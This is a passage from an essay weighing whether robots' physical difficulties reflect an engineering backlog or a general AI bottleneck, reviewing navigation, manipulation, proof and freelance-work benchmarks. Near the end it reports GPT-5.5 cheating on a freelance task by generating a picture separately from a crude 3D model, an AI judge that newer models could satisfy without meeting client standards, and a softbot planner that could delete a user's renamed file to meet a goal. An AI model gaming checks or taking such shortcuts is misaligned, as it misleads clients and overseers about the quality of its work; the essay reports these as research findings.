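OmniNav had the highest success rate of four specialised navigation programs, 8.74% on a four-legged robot. It managed 1.96% on a wheeled robot and 0% on a humanoid. Even 8.74% overstates how well it followed directions, because that figure counts runs in which the robot stopped at the final goal. On average, OmniNav strictly completed only 1.94% of the steps in its instructions. But its published score on R2R-CE is 69.5%, so the low result can't mean that it is generally unable to follow directions.

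Part of the drop comes from the robots' bodies. Falls made up 60 to 80% of the humanoid's failures, while the wheeled robot mostly failed by stopping too early or not signalling that it had arrived. The wording of the instructions also contributed. Rewriting them in the first person raised OmniNav's success rate on the four-legged robot from 8.74% to 14.47%, which suggests that the program had learned particular phrasings. Sun and colleagues did not test general-purpose models such as Astra, so their results are evidence about specialised training and bodies that are hard to control.

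*NavSpace* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,228 instructions that depend more on a sense of space than on spotting landmarks. In one, the agent must imagine being the television in front of it and then move to the television's front-left, which is on the agent's own right. The researchers included each instruction only after a person had completed it. Every general-purpose model succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers also tested three specialised models on a real four-legged robot, with 50 instructions each, and the models succeeded 6%, 14% and 32% of the time.

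When Yang and colleagues questioned GPT-5 about its failed runs, it sometimes gave the right answer about a distance or a change of viewpoint, even though it had made a move during the run that contradicted that answer. So a model's score on questions about pictures can overstate how well it will navigate.

*MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) automatically checked models' spatial reports for contradictions. For example, if a model reports that a lamp is east of a table and the table is east of a door, it must also place the lamp east of the door. A model's score is the share of these checks it passes. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged between 0.44 and 0.52, while five people averaged 0.96 on a tenth of the same cases. The models scored lowest on directions, below 0.38, and higher on sizes and distances. Most of the checks only measure consistency, so a model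 with a consistently wrong picture of a room could pass them.

The strongest models in Zhou and colleagues' tests came out more than a year after GPT-5, which was released in 2025. *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these newer models on long trips in copies of 30 real places that hobbyists had built in the video game Minecraft, including Midtown Manhattan, Buckingham Palace and a steep hill in Chile. In each of the 180 tasks, the model has to visit 2 to 12 stops in order, and it may need to open doors and climb stairs or ladders. The game keeps running while the model thinks.

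GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%. The best model with publicly available weights, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, completed 23.9%. Every model did worse indoors. Astra dropped from 87.2% outdoors to 81.8% indoors, and Opus 5.5 from 78.4% to 63.6%.

These tasks mainly test whether an agent can find a route to each stop, because the game's map marks where the stops are. An agent can see on the map that the Queen's Bedroom is 20 metres to the east and still have to find the corridor that leads there. Many of the places are also famous, so the models may have learned something about their layout from text and photographs. Cao and colleagues report no human score, which makes it hard to judge how good 85.6% is.

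### How the runs go wrong

Four kinds of failure recur across these experiments.

| Failure | Example | Mainly a failure of |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping in the wrong place, or not stopping | The program Uni-NaVid reached the goal in 26% of runs on a four-legged robot but stopped there in 2% | Reasoning |
| Losing track across views | The robot dog turned after the third pillar instead of the second | Memory |
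| Forgetting the body | The robot dog turned before its rear was through the doorway | Perception and reasoning |
| Not recovering once stuck | DeepSeek spent over two hours in the same few rooms | Reasoning and memory |

Zhou and colleagues give the most detailed account of bad stops and failed recoveries. Opus 5.5 failed 18 routes in one set of 100, and they had a separate copy of the model go through the logs of those failures frame by frame. No person checked its diagnoses, so the exact counts are uncertain.

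In seven cases the model picked the wrong object or opening early on. In one, it was told to look for glass information panels and mistook the first glass display case it saw for the target, although the correct doorway was straight ahead. In five cases it took roughly the right route but stopped at the wrong spot, once 3.03 metres from the goal when the limit was 3 metres. In four it failed to find a landmark and kept searching further away, once ending up 34 metres off. The last two failures came from obstacles that the interface didn't report.

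The model seldom turned back, although the right alternative had appeared in its pictures in 14 of the 18 runs. It often had time to look again, since in 14 runs it stopped with more than 200 of its 500 moves unused. In 15 runs, it said in its closing message that it couldn't confirm it had arrived. A person with the same doubt would probably go back to the last junction, so the model's failure to act on doubt matters as much as its failure to see.

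Recovery also separates the strong models from the weak ones in *Mine Odyssey*. In the copy of the White House, DeepSeek and Astra entered by the same door and reached the same blocked passage. DeepSeek recognised that it was blocked, then wandered through nearby rooms for 142.7 minutes until it ran out of steps. Astra went back, found another doorway and reached the Queen's Bedroom in 2.4 minutes. Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 51.7% of its turns in long stretches of staying in one spot, often repeatedly reopening the map, compared with 2.7% for Astra.

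The models still sometimes misread pictures. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. More time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text.

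That last result suggests that some visual errors happen before reasoning begins, so more reasoning can't correct them. Models from different companies also share some of these errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that on 16% of its 2,876 visual questions, all eight models it first tested failed on all three tries.

Perception is therefore the main weakness in questions about pictures, while poor choices seem to be the bigger problem in the Opus 5.5 logs. These findings are compatible because counting mugs without steam requires seeing finer detail than following a hallway, which mostly requires noticing doorways and furniture. An agent that moves can also get closer and look again, unlike a model answering questions about a single photograph.

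In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to trace each navigation failure to a single ability. At every step, they compared what a system perceived, remembered, planned and decided with what it should have, and looked for the error that caused the failure. Perception was the most common cause in two of the three systems they tested, and planning in the third. But no ability caused more than about 31% of failures in any system. The researchers deliberately generated difficult instructions, so ordinary use might produce a different mix. Still, the even spread fits premise 1, that these abilities have to work together.

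### Stairs and doors

In all these tests, the model decides where to go and something else moves the body. For a walking robot, moving can be harder than deciding where to go. In *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (March 2026), Quanta Magazine asked two engineers whether their best-known humanoids could handle any staircase or doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, said, "Not reliably." Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, the maker of Atlas, said, "I don't think it's totally solved."

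The robots could probably manage a particular staircase or door, but managing any staircase or door is harder. Ten years earlier, humanoids fell over constantly, and training in simulation has since taught them to walk fluidly. But a robot that touches things also has to control how hard it pushes. An ordinary egg and a steel one look alike but need very different grips. Most of today's trained robots learn which positions to move their limbs through, and they handle delicate jobs by moving slowly.

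The door experiments of 2026 fit this account. Tang and colleagues' wheel-legged robot did worse on doors it hadn't practised on in simulation, even though they were similar to the ones it had. Huh and colleagues' kitchen demonstration with Astra is impressive evidence about deciding what to do in a new room, but it doesn't show how often a robot manages to climb an unfamiliar staircase.

### Which gap is closing?

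General-purpose models are quickly catching up with people at following routes and finding objects in simulated buildings. On the same 100 routes, GPT-5.5 succeeded 46% of the time, GPT-5.6 57% and GPT-6 Astra 76%. Between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the success rate rose from 71% to 82%, while the typical time per route fell from 3.8 minutes to 1.1 and the cost from $0.70 to $0.14. In *Mine Odyssey*, Opus 5 scored 51% and Opus 5.5 scored 74%. Premise 3 is close to false for this kind of navigation, and the models got this far without anyone building a separate navigation program.

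The evidence is thinner for real robots. Fable 5, the model on the robot dog, succeeded on 68% of the simulated routes, well below the newest models, so a newer model might do better on the same errands. A stronger model should be better at counting pillars and at allowing for the robot's rear end. But it still wouldn't be told directly that a 90° turn had come out as 11°, and it wouldn't improve a humanoid's sense of touch.

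Moving among people remains the least tested ability. The buildings in Zhou and colleagues' simulations are empty. Sun and colleagues' simulations include pedestrians, and the best of their specialised programs, controlling a wheeled robot, ended 45% of attempts in the right place behind the person it was following. How Astra or Opus 5.5 would do among the same pedestrians is an open question. That test would be closer to navigating a real street than any test in an empty house.

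Nearly all these tests also end after a few minutes and start over, with no memory carried over from the last run. Zhou and colleagues point out that a household robot would have to keep working in the same home day after day, while people move the furniture, its battery runs down and the effects of its earlier mistakes remain.

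## Is the remaining difficulty a backlog of engineering?

A better sensor would have prevented the robot dog's wrong turn on the way to the fire hydrant, without any new idea about intelligence. On the backlog view, most of the gap between robots and people is like this. Machines lag because they are short of computing power, training data, accurate simulators, good hands and reliable parts, and engineers know roughly how to supply each.

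Fixing one shortage may also produce little visible progress until engineers have fixed the others. A robot with a fast computer and plenty of training data still drops the cup if its hand is poor. That would explain why robots seemed stuck for decades and then improved quickly. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, told AIhub (2026) that humanoids at the RoboCup soccer competition now fall over much less. Biswas credited the combination of better hardware, algorithms and training rather than any single innovation.

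### Computing power

Moravec thought the main shortage was computing power, and in 1984 he estimated its size. He started with the retina, because neuroscientists had partly worked out what its circuits compute. A typical research computer needed about two minutes to do what the retina does to one image. The eye handles ten images a second, and Moravec assumed that the visual part of the brain does a thousand times as much work on each image as the retina does, so vision requires the equivalent of 10,000 retina operations per second. He concluded that computers were 100,000 times too slow for human vision. The whole brain is about ten times larger than the visual system, so computers were a million times too slow to match a person.

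Moravec mistakenly converted 10,000 operations per second into 3 million per hour. The correct figure is 36 million, which would make computers 12 million times too slow. The error hardly affects his forecast. He expected computing speed per dollar to grow a thousandfold every decade, so a millionfold gain would take twenty years and bring human equivalence in about 2004. The extra factor of 12 adds less than four years.

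He estimated that the fastest supercomputers of the time were only 1,000 times too slow. They performed roughly a billion operations per second, so his target was about a trillion, or 10¹². Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ of the low-precision operations that neural networks use per second. One chip therefore exceeds the target by a factor of about a thousand, and still exceeds it easily once the slip is corrected.

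Robots did not match people in 2004, and they still don't, so either Moravec's target was far too low or computing speed was not enough. His estimate covered only running a finished program, and training one takes more computation. But at 10¹² operations per second, a human brain would perform about 6 × 10²⁰ operations in its first twenty years, which an H100 at full speed could do in a week. If the estimate is anywhere near right, today's programs learn much less from each operation than a growing child does. More chips can partly make up for this inefficiency, but it is hard to describe it as a shortage of hardware.

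### Data that nobody had written down

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Robots have no comparable store of recorded movement. In *Robot startups are trying everything*, the newsletter Understanding AI reports that the largest openly available collection has 3,500 hours of robots performing tasks, about seven months of one person's waking life. The startup Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could record the work with cameras on the cleaners' caps and sell the recordings to robotics companies. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, calls the shortage of data a "chicken-and-egg problem", because working robots would produce plenty of data but need data before they can work.

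Data on touch is even scarcer. The RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory, contrasts the abundance of video and audio online with the lack of data on force and touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks shows why this matters with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. A video of her first attempt would show how her fingers moved but not what she felt. Brooks adds that people could record, transmit and replay sound and pictures long before computers learned from them, but that nobody has yet developed the same technology for touch.

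Researchers therefore use substitutes for real robot data, such as simulations, videos of people, and recordings of people using hand-held grippers. Sergey Levine, a robot-learning researcher at the company Physical Intelligence, argues in his essay *Sporks of AGI* that these should supplement real data but cannot replace it. He says a substitute can teach only behaviour that works both in the substitute and on the robot. A more capable model is also better at distinguishing the substitute from the real robot, so it transfers less of what it learns. Researchers can hide the differences, but this also deprives the model of information it could have used.

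One of his readers objected that a tennis player can build most of the skill through drills before facing real opponents, so the open question is how much real data a robot needs. *Imitation Learning with Precisely Labeled Human Demonstrations* (2025) partly supports this objection. In simulation, programs trained only on demonstrations with a hand-held gripper reached 88.1% of the performance of programs trained on robot demonstrations. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, including Levine, found in 2025 that videos of people improved a robot's performance only once its model had trained on enough varied robot data. If that holds generally, companies need a large stock of expensive data before cheap data becomes useful.

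### Why simulation works better for walking than for hammering

The sim-to-real gap exists because a program learns whatever succeeds in the simulator, including tricks that work only there. The gap is small for walking. The company Figure simulated its humanoid robot trying to walk millions of times, which gave it years of practice in a few hours, and the real robot could then walk too. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) quotes an explanation from Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, that "the floor doesn't do anything." It stays still whatever the robot does, so it is easy to simulate.

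How a hammer moves in the hand depends on friction. Suppose a robot with two fingers lifts a half-kilogram hammer, which weighs 4.9 newtons. If each finger presses with force F, friction can hold up a weight of at most 2μF, where μ measures how well the surfaces grip. If the simulator sets μ to 0.5, 4.9 newtons per finger is just enough, and the program may learn to press with 5. But if the real μ is 0.4, each finger needs about 6.1 newtons, so the hammer slips.

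Engineers often deal with such errors by randomly varying the simulator's settings. If μ ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 during training, the program learns to press with at least 8.2 newtons. That force holds the hammer, but it might crush a full paper cup of the same weight. A person would press gently and tighten their grip if they felt the cup slip, which requires a sense of touch.

Hammering is also harder to learn by trial and error, because a robot that starts with random movements may never hit the nail and so never earn a reward. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot failed to learn when researchers rewarded only complete success. With extra rewards for partial progress, it learned in 50 hours but held the hammer awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and had better technique.

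Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to close the gap by varying the simulations, generating 5,704 hours of practice in 94,200 simulated environments. The resulting model could control a real robot well enough to put an apple on a plate. They tested only rigid and hinged objects, and left cloth, rope, food and tight insertions for future work. Understanding AI reports that most of the experts it interviewed doubt that simulation alone will be enough. More accurate simulated physics could eventually be enough for cloth and rope. People are harder to simulate, although the self-play driving experiments suggest that a rough imitation of them is good enough for some kinds of traffic.

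### Hands, heat and falls

Newman's September 2026 list of obstacles starts with hands. A human hand can move in roughly two dozen independent ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands match it in one respect, with as many as 27 independent movements or thousands of sensors in a fingertip. But Newman reports that none of these tiny sensors can survive heavy use, and that no robot hand combines the flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability of a human one.

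Legs bring other problems, since most humanoids fall over if their motors stop. According to a second article in the same newsletter, Understanding AI (2026), the widely used Unitree G1 can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs ten minutes to cool down. After thousands of steps, some of Agility Robotics' robots began to collapse whenever they crouched, but worked normally once they stood up again. Making the robots more intelligent would not have fixed this fault. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing over time, so crouching disconnected a cable and straightening the leg pushed it back in.

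Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, doubts that hardware is the main obstacle. He told Quanta Magazine that people who blame it are "making excuses", because today's robots are very capable when a person controls them remotely. The motors and sensors are the same whether a person or a program controls the robot, so much of the shortfall is in the programs, at least for tasks that remote operators can do. The comparison can't show whether the programs lack practice or lack some ability, because the operator brings decades of experience with objects. Remote operators get little sense of what the robot is touching, so even they struggle with delicate work.

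### How small errors add up

The arithmetic of the Stanford Cart's twenty moves gets much harsher on a longer job. If the steps are independent and any failure ruins the job, these are the chances of finishing it:

| Chance that each step succeeds | Job of 20 steps | Job of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 82% |

A robot that gets 99% of steps right looks competent in a short demonstration but would finish a 200-step job only about 13% of the time. Making errors ten times rarer would raise that to 82%. Present robots are far less reliable. Physical Intelligence's robot succeeds at 52% of short household tasks, so it would complete five in a row about 4% of the time.

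People also make mistakes often, but they usually notice and recover. If the robot with 99% reliability could repair nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 would ruin the job, and it would complete 82% of the 200-step jobs without better parts. Engineers can program recovery from errors they expect, such as a dropped cup. Recovering from an unexpected error requires working out what went wrong, which is much closer to what the other side means by intelligence.

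### From a demonstration to ordinary use

A robot that works may still take decades to become common. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, separates four processes that people often confuse:

| Process | Time it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A research idea becomes a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Models of neurons date from 1943, but deep learning took over image labelling only in 2012 |
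| Hype builds up | Can be very quick | Adverts for "AI agents" went from absent to everywhere on San Francisco's buses after mid-2025 |
| A finished product spreads widely | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix dates from 1969, and Microsoft adopted its descendant Linux in 2012 |
| The technology reshapes the economy | More than 50 years of wide use | Electricity in homes, container shipping |

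Linux worked well long before Microsoft adopted it, so slow adoption isn't a sign that a technology lacks some essential ability. The rarity of household robots is therefore weak evidence for a general bottleneck. But slow adoption can't explain why a robot in a laboratory fails to open an unfamiliar door.

Mapping is a closer example. Brooks, in *Deployment at scale takes decades*, recalls that in 1985 he and two researchers in Toulouse independently proposed that a robot could correct its map when it recognised a place it had been before. This idea became part of SLAM. Making it practical took hundreds of people about thirty years, and doing it with cameras at large scale also required cheap graphics processors. Brooks had argued that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence, yet sustained work and better chips made this piece of it practical.

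### The precedent of computer vision

Computer vision, which researchers long considered one of AI's intrinsically hard problems, is the best precedent for the backlog view. In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima described a neural network that applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, so it can recognise a cat wherever it appears. Researchers had a good method for training such networks by the end of the 1980s, but for another twenty years most vision programs relied on hand-designed rules about edges, shapes and shading.

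In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's group trained a large network of this kind on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate in that year's main image-recognition contest was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. As Narayanan points out, most of the ideas were old, but the processors and the huge set of labelled photographs were new.

Walking has a similar history. Sangbae Kim, an engineer at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that people had attempted trial-and-error learning on robots long ago, but robots with conventional motors broke when they made mistakes. Kim developed springier electric motors that could absorb impacts. These became cheap over the past decade, and trial-and-error learning then solved much of the problem.

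Brooks thinks dexterity differs from vision. Fukushima's design for vision copied structures biologists had found in the brains of cats and monkeys, and cameras already delivered usable pictures. Nobody yet knows what the equivalents for touch would be. Frank Park, who co-wrote a standard robotics textbook, told Quanta Magazine that today's robot models are "doomed to fail" because their design doesn't let them learn about force at a basic level. If Brooks or Park is right, robots need a new idea and the backlog view is wrong about hands. But the idea would concern touch and force, and a program that proves theorems could do without it, so the lack of it would not be a general bottleneck either.

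The precedent is also subject to selection bias, because people remember vision for its sudden improvement. Anyone could have made the same argument about any unsolved problem, and in the case of Moravec's forecast for 2004, the faster hardware arrived without the expected result.

### Could the list be one problem?

Moravec's list of shortages had one main entry in 1984, and Newman's has fourteen. Engineers often discover new obstacles as they clear old ones, but a long list of separate faults can also have a common cause.

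Pathak suggests a possible common cause. He told Fortune (2025) that when people pick up a bottle or climb stairs, they use their eyes to "continuously correct" what they are doing, and he called this interaction "the root reason for human general intelligence". If robots can't correct themselves quickly in situations they haven't practised, they would need simulators with exactly the right friction, because they couldn't adjust a grip that turned out to be too weak. They would also need demonstrations with every kind of cup, fail at long jobs because they couldn't repair their errors, and require days of preparation for each new workplace. This one gap would cause four of the shortages, but not the overheating motors or loose cables.

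Some items on Newman's list also restate the problem. They include judgement, common sense and re-planning after surprises, such as a stuck bolt or a child darting into the kitchen. An engineering backlog consists of problems that are already understood, but nobody can write a specification for handling events that nobody has thought of.

Defenders of the backlog view can reply that ordinary engineering might produce the missing ability. Pathak expects a model that trains in enough varied simulated worlds and bodies to learn to adapt to the real world. Skild has some evidence for this from walking. After the equivalent of 1,000 years of simulated practice, its model could still control a four-legged robot when engineers sawed the legs in half. General-purpose models also became good at unfamiliar puzzle games without anyone programming that ability into them. So even if one capacity is missing,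 as the general-bottleneck view holds, more data and computing power could supply it.

### Tests that could separate the two views

The two views make different predictions about three things that researchers can measure.

| Question | If the problem is a backlog | If robots lack one general capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Do failures shrink smoothly as data grows? | Yes, as long as the sensors and hardware are good enough | They level off, however much data engineers add |
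| Does a fix in one place help in others? | Yes, in similar situations | The same fault keeps returning in new forms |
| Does a better general model improve many physical tasks at once? | Only a little, because each task also has its own shortages | Yes, if the model has gained the missing capacity |

On the first question, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained more than 100 simulated robot programs and found that the failure rate fell smoothly with the number of demonstrations, N, in proportion to N^(−a). For putting a peg into a hole with 10 millimetres of clearance, a was 0.72, so halving the failures took about 2.6 times as much data. With 4 millimetres of clearance, a was only 0.19, and halving the failures took about 38 times as much. If that trend continued, making failures ten times rarer would take more than 100,000 times as much data. They also estimated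 a limit of precision, about 2.35 millimetres for the peg, that no amount of data would overcome. Better sensors and better demonstrations moved the limit, as the backlog view predicts.

The kind of data also matters, and variety seems to help more than volume. In *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026), a robot learning to stack cups stopped improving much as it received more demonstrations in the same simulated worlds. Its performance in unfamiliar scenes kept rising when the researchers spread 1,000 demonstrations over more worlds, from 10 up to 1,000. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) found steady but diminishing gains from training with up to 16 different objects. In *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), additional demonstrations of a single task sometimes made performance worse. Even smooth improvement with more data is not very reassuring, though, if a person could learn the same task from a few examples.

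The evidence on the second question is mixed. Waymo's trouble with roadworks came back after a software update, much as we would expect if the system lacked a capacity. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that Understanding AI visited, a robot needed about five minutes of training for each new item. Physical Intelligence needed 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to teach its robot to turn a sock inside out. But in August 2026 two companies, Generalist and Skild, announced models that can learn a new task from a single demonstration. A harder test would be to change the task slightly. Pete Florence, who runs Generalist, gives the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then given a backpack with buckles.

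The answer to the third question seems to depend on the task. Each new general-purpose model has brought better navigation scores, so navigation does draw on abilities that these models also use elsewhere. Controlling a hand looks different. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added the same small component for producing movements to nine vision-language models and trained them all on the same robot data. In three sets of simulated tasks, these models did better than models without earlier training. But a model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it controlled the robot, and extra training in skills such as judging depth didn't reliably help. The main weakness was the image-processing part of the model, which improved when the researchers trained it on information about movement.

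*From Intention to Execution* (2025) suggests one reason why general ability doesn't carry over well. Models trained to control robots lost some of their original language ability, and small changes in an instruction's wording could make them fail. Both results favour the view that the remaining difficulty in handling objects is a backlog of engineering, because a shared capacity should have helped more. But they come from fairly small models. The largest that Zhang and colleagues tested had 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). A more decisive experiment would keep the robot and its training data the same, replace the model with one as capable as Astra, and count how many different tasks improve.

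## Does difficulty in the physical world hold back AI in general?

Better general-purpose models have made robots better at navigating, but have helped them less with handling objects. The argument for a general bottleneck needs a connection in the other direction, in which AI systems that struggle in streets and kitchens also struggle with law, medicine and mathematics. The basis for this connection is Premise 2, that abstract thought depends on moving and sensing. If that is right, an AI system that navigates badly should do badly at nearly every demanding task.

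### Proofs and programs

Mathematics is the clearest evidence against a general bottleneck. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, the language AlphaProof used. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step.

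Anthropic's *Claude Fable* describes Fable 5, released in June 2026, as able to work on a programming project for days, writing its own tests as it goes. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its successor, Fable 5.2, helped the company's engineers move large programs to new systems, work that would otherwise have been infeasible. Fable 5.2 also wrote out a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

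Fable 5 can keep track of a programming project for days, yet the robot dog running on it lost count of three pillars and caught its rear on a door frame. Today's models are an imperfect test of premise 2, because they can see and they find their way through simulated houses fairly well. AlphaProof is a better test, since it solved olympiad problems without a camera or a body.

A defender of premise 2 can reply that intelligence depends on the brain's machinery for controlling a body, rather than on the body itself. Foresight Institute's *Is Robo Habilis a gateway to Intelligence?* considers the objection that a blind, paralysed person is still intelligent. It answers that such a person's brain still contains the machinery that evolved to control a body, and that people build most of their higher concepts from that machinery by analogy. It also predicts that a robot without human-like control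 of its hands would never be as fluent in English as a person, but language models have no hands and their English is fluent.

The models may have learned what that machinery produces from text written by people who had it. If so, a machine can get what it needs for abstract thought without first learning to move, and the strong version of premise 2 is still wrong.

We also can't safely infer general ability from success in mathematics. According to Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), some people wonder whether the Riemann proof is the beginning of superintelligence. But the problem had a fixed statement and a program could check every step of the answer, and very little paid work meets both conditions.

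### A robot made of software

Brooks wanted mobile robots to be the foundation of AI research. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), Oren Etzioni agreed to consider complete agents in real environments, but pointed out that operating systems and databases are real environments too. A machine could therefore deal with an open world entirely inside a computer. Etzioni called robotics "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a basis for AI research. He thought it insufficient because the mechanics of seeing and moving could distract from the questions about planning and knowledge that he considered central.

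His group built an example, a "softbot" called Rodney. *Building Softbots for UNIX*, by Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, describes how it acted by typing commands into the UNIX operating system and sensed by reading the output. No agent could have a complete list of the files on every machine it could reach, and Rodney's information went out of date as users logged in and out and renamed or deleted things. Its designers couldn't supply a complete model of this world, so they let it mark a statement as true, false or unknown.

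When a planner lacks information, it may meet a goal by changing the facts instead of finding them out. Suppose a user asks Rodney to find the file called "core-dump" and delete it. Rodney could rename the user's unfinished paper "core-dump" and then delete it. The researchers prevented this by labelling some goals "find out", which required Rodney to discover the answer without changing the thing it was asking about. Rodney also couldn't plan everything in advance, because the right commands depended on folders it hadn't yet seen. It planned a little, ran a command, read the result and carried on planning.

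Today's coding agents work in much the same loop. They became useful in real software environments without anyone solving robotics first, which supports the first half of Etzioni's claim. The racing drone Swift supports the second half, because it beat human champions in the physical world but gained no other abilities.

Etzioni was less successful in excluding perception. He and his colleagues counted noisy senses and the representation of shapes among the "peripheral" problems that software avoids. Typed commands do avoid them, but much professional software requires a user to look at a screen and click. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* identifies this kind of computer use as current agents' weakest skill.

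Software also varies in how open it is. *Real-SWE Benchmark* (Specific Labs, 2026) uses private code from real companies, whose billing rules and habits appear nowhere on the public internet. The best model, Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8% of attempts. The exact figure means little because this is Specific Labs' own test and has only ten tasks. Still, that performance falls far short of working unattended for days, as a model can on programs it understands.

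### Law without a referee

The best argument for a shared bottleneck starts from this variation. Narayanan, who doubts Moravec's paradox, thinks people have drawn the wrong conclusion from chess. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* cites IBM's question-answering system Watson, which excelled in narrow demonstrations but failed when people tried to use it in real settings.

Narayanan suggests two reasons why open domains such as law are harder. One is that they lack a verifier, a fast and accurate way to tell good answers from bad. AlphaZero could play millions of games and learn the result of each, but a program that writes millions of legal arguments has no immediate way to learn which ones are good. The other reason is limited knowledge. An AI system can't quickly become superhuman at medical reasoning if it needs facts that medicine hasn't discovered.

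Both reasons also apply in a kitchen or on a street, where feedback is slow and much is unknown. The two kinds of difficulty could therefore have a common source, as the general-bottleneck view requires. But a general bottleneck would be a capacity that machines lack, and Narayanan is describing something missing from the task. People have no verifier for legal arguments either, and he says the same factors limit human reasoning.

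A recent result supports the first reason. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best agent scores 75.5% on tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that would take a professional several hours. Experts prepared these tasks for testing, so AI seems to handle a good deal of legal work once someone has settled what counts as doing it well.

Lee reaches a similar position from robotics, where the sim-to-real gap is small for walking and large for hammering. Lee thinks the gap is also small for Go, programming and mathematics, where the simulation follows the same rules as the real task. It is large for most office work, because almost every profession involves other people and the wider world, which nobody can simulate well.

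Suppose a developer trains a program to negotiate rents against a simulated landlord who always gives in after the third refusal. The program will learn to refuse three times, but a real landlord may let the flat to somebody else after the second refusal. The program then fails for the same reason as the robot that learned to hold a hammer too loosely, even though nothing in this example is physical.

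Lee infers that the large disruptions many people expect in other professions in 2027 or 2028 won't arrive on that schedule. That may be too confident, because training doesn't always require a good simulation of people. The self-play driving program practised with crude copies of itself and then coped well with recorded human traffic, although that test didn't require it to negotiate with people.

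### Freelance work as a test

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how well AI does open-ended work with no physical part. It consists of 240 projects that people had already completed, mostly for pay, including animations, floor plans, games, data analysis and music editing. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as readily as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

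| Date | Best result | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 99 |

The November figure comes from Anthropic, the July one from the Center for AI Safety.

The best model completes only 41.3% of these projects, and physical problems such as poor grip or slippery floors can't explain its failures. Something besides the physical world must therefore make work hard for AI. A lack of navigation skill doesn't seem to be the reason either, because GPT-6 Astra finds objects in simulated homes about as well as a person does but completes only about 21% of the projects.

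The rate's rise of more than sixteenfold in thirteen months is just as important. If the early agents had lacked a capacity that only a new idea about intelligence could supply, the rate should have stayed very low. Some of the improvement came from the setup rather than the models. For the July tests, the researchers gave agents up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent that criticised the work until it met that agent's standard. These changes are fairly ordinary engineering, so they give little support to the idea of a missing capacity.

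The failures in the first round seem to reflect a lack of checking more than a lack of cleverness. Evaluators found incomplete work in 35.7% of deliverables and corrupted files in 17.6%. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of the 8 minutes the client had asked for, and a house looked different from one view to the next. Later models produced better work but could still cheat. When asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it, GPT-5.5 produced a crude model and made the picture separately with an image generator. Rodney's designers had worried about a similar trick with the renamed file.

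Such things are hard to catch, which matters for Narayanan's point about verifiers. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists and found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The Center for AI Safety then built an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The researchers tuned it on older models until its overall pass rate matched the human evaluators'. But it passed far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people passed 6.25%. If a company used this judge to train a model, the model would partly be learning to produce work that the judge accepts but a client would not.

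Agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. Current models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, both of which a professional does quickly.

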